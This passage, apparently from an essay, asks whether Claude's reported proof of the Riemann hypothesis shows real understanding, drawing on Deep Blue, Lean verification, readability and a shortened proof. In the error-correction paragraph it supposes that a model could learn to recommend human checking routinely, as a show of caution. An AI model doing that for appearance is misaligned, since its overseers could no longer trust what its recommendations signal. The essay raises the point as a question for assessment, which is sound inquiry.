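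Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, adds that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far. But Deep Blue also needed a way to judge which positions were good. Even if Claude searched a lot, it may have relied on understanding to decide where to search.

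The proof is very strong evidence of an ability to draw consequences. Some of the credit belongs to Alpöge, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Number theory also suits a language model, because a lack of contact with physical things such as bridges and coconuts hardly matters there.

The proof is also good evidence that Claude can apply knowledge to new cases, since no one had proved the hypothesis before and Claude couldn't have recited a proof. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which lets it discover a principle while working on a new problem. They think models are weaker at fluid understanding, mainly on the evidence that models struggle with a set of abstract puzzles. The Riemann proof makes it hard to maintain that models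 can use only ready-made procedures, but it doesn't show whether Claude would recognise the same idea in an unrelated problem. One way to find out would be to change an assumption of the theorem and ask Claude which step of the proof fails.

It is harder to tell how well Claude corrects mistakes, because a finished proof doesn't record the failed attempts. Lean rejects invalid steps, so Claude could have left it to detect the errors and only repaired them. Anthropic reports that, for an earlier, partial result on the hypothesis, Claude recommended having a human number theorist check its findings. That was sensible, but a model could learn to recommend this routinely. A better test would be to give Claude an ordinary written argument with a subtle flaw, and no program to check it with.

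The evidence is weakest for explanation. Alpöge released no readable account with the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page guide written with Claude and two other AI systems. It is meant to be readable, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

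De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be shareable and intelligible and should give people understanding. This proposal about what mathematicians should value and call a proof doesn't settle whether Claude understands the argument, since a professor can understand something that none of her students can follow. But if mathematicians asked Claude for a clear explanation and questioned it closely, and it still couldn't give one, that would be evidence that it doesn't understand why the theorem is true.

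A shorter version of the proof may be more revealing. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Beckmann and Queloz regard covering many facts with few principles as a mark of mature understanding. The shorter version is evidence of such understanding if it replaces thousands of separate arguments with a few general ones, but much weaker evidence if it mostly removes repetition and unnecessary steps. The Boston Review mentions a philosophical account on which understanding a proof means reconstructing its underlying plan. On that account, if Claude understands the proof, it should be able to say which parts are essential and what each contributes.

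Even then, it might be unclear what understood the proof. If many instances each worked on a part, perhaps none of them could follow all of it. Mathematicians have faced a similar situation. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, took about a hundred authors and thousands of pages, and very few people have ever understood all of it. The authors could still explain their own parts and answer questions about them, and mathematicians could ask an instance of Claude the same kinds of questions about the lemmas it proved.
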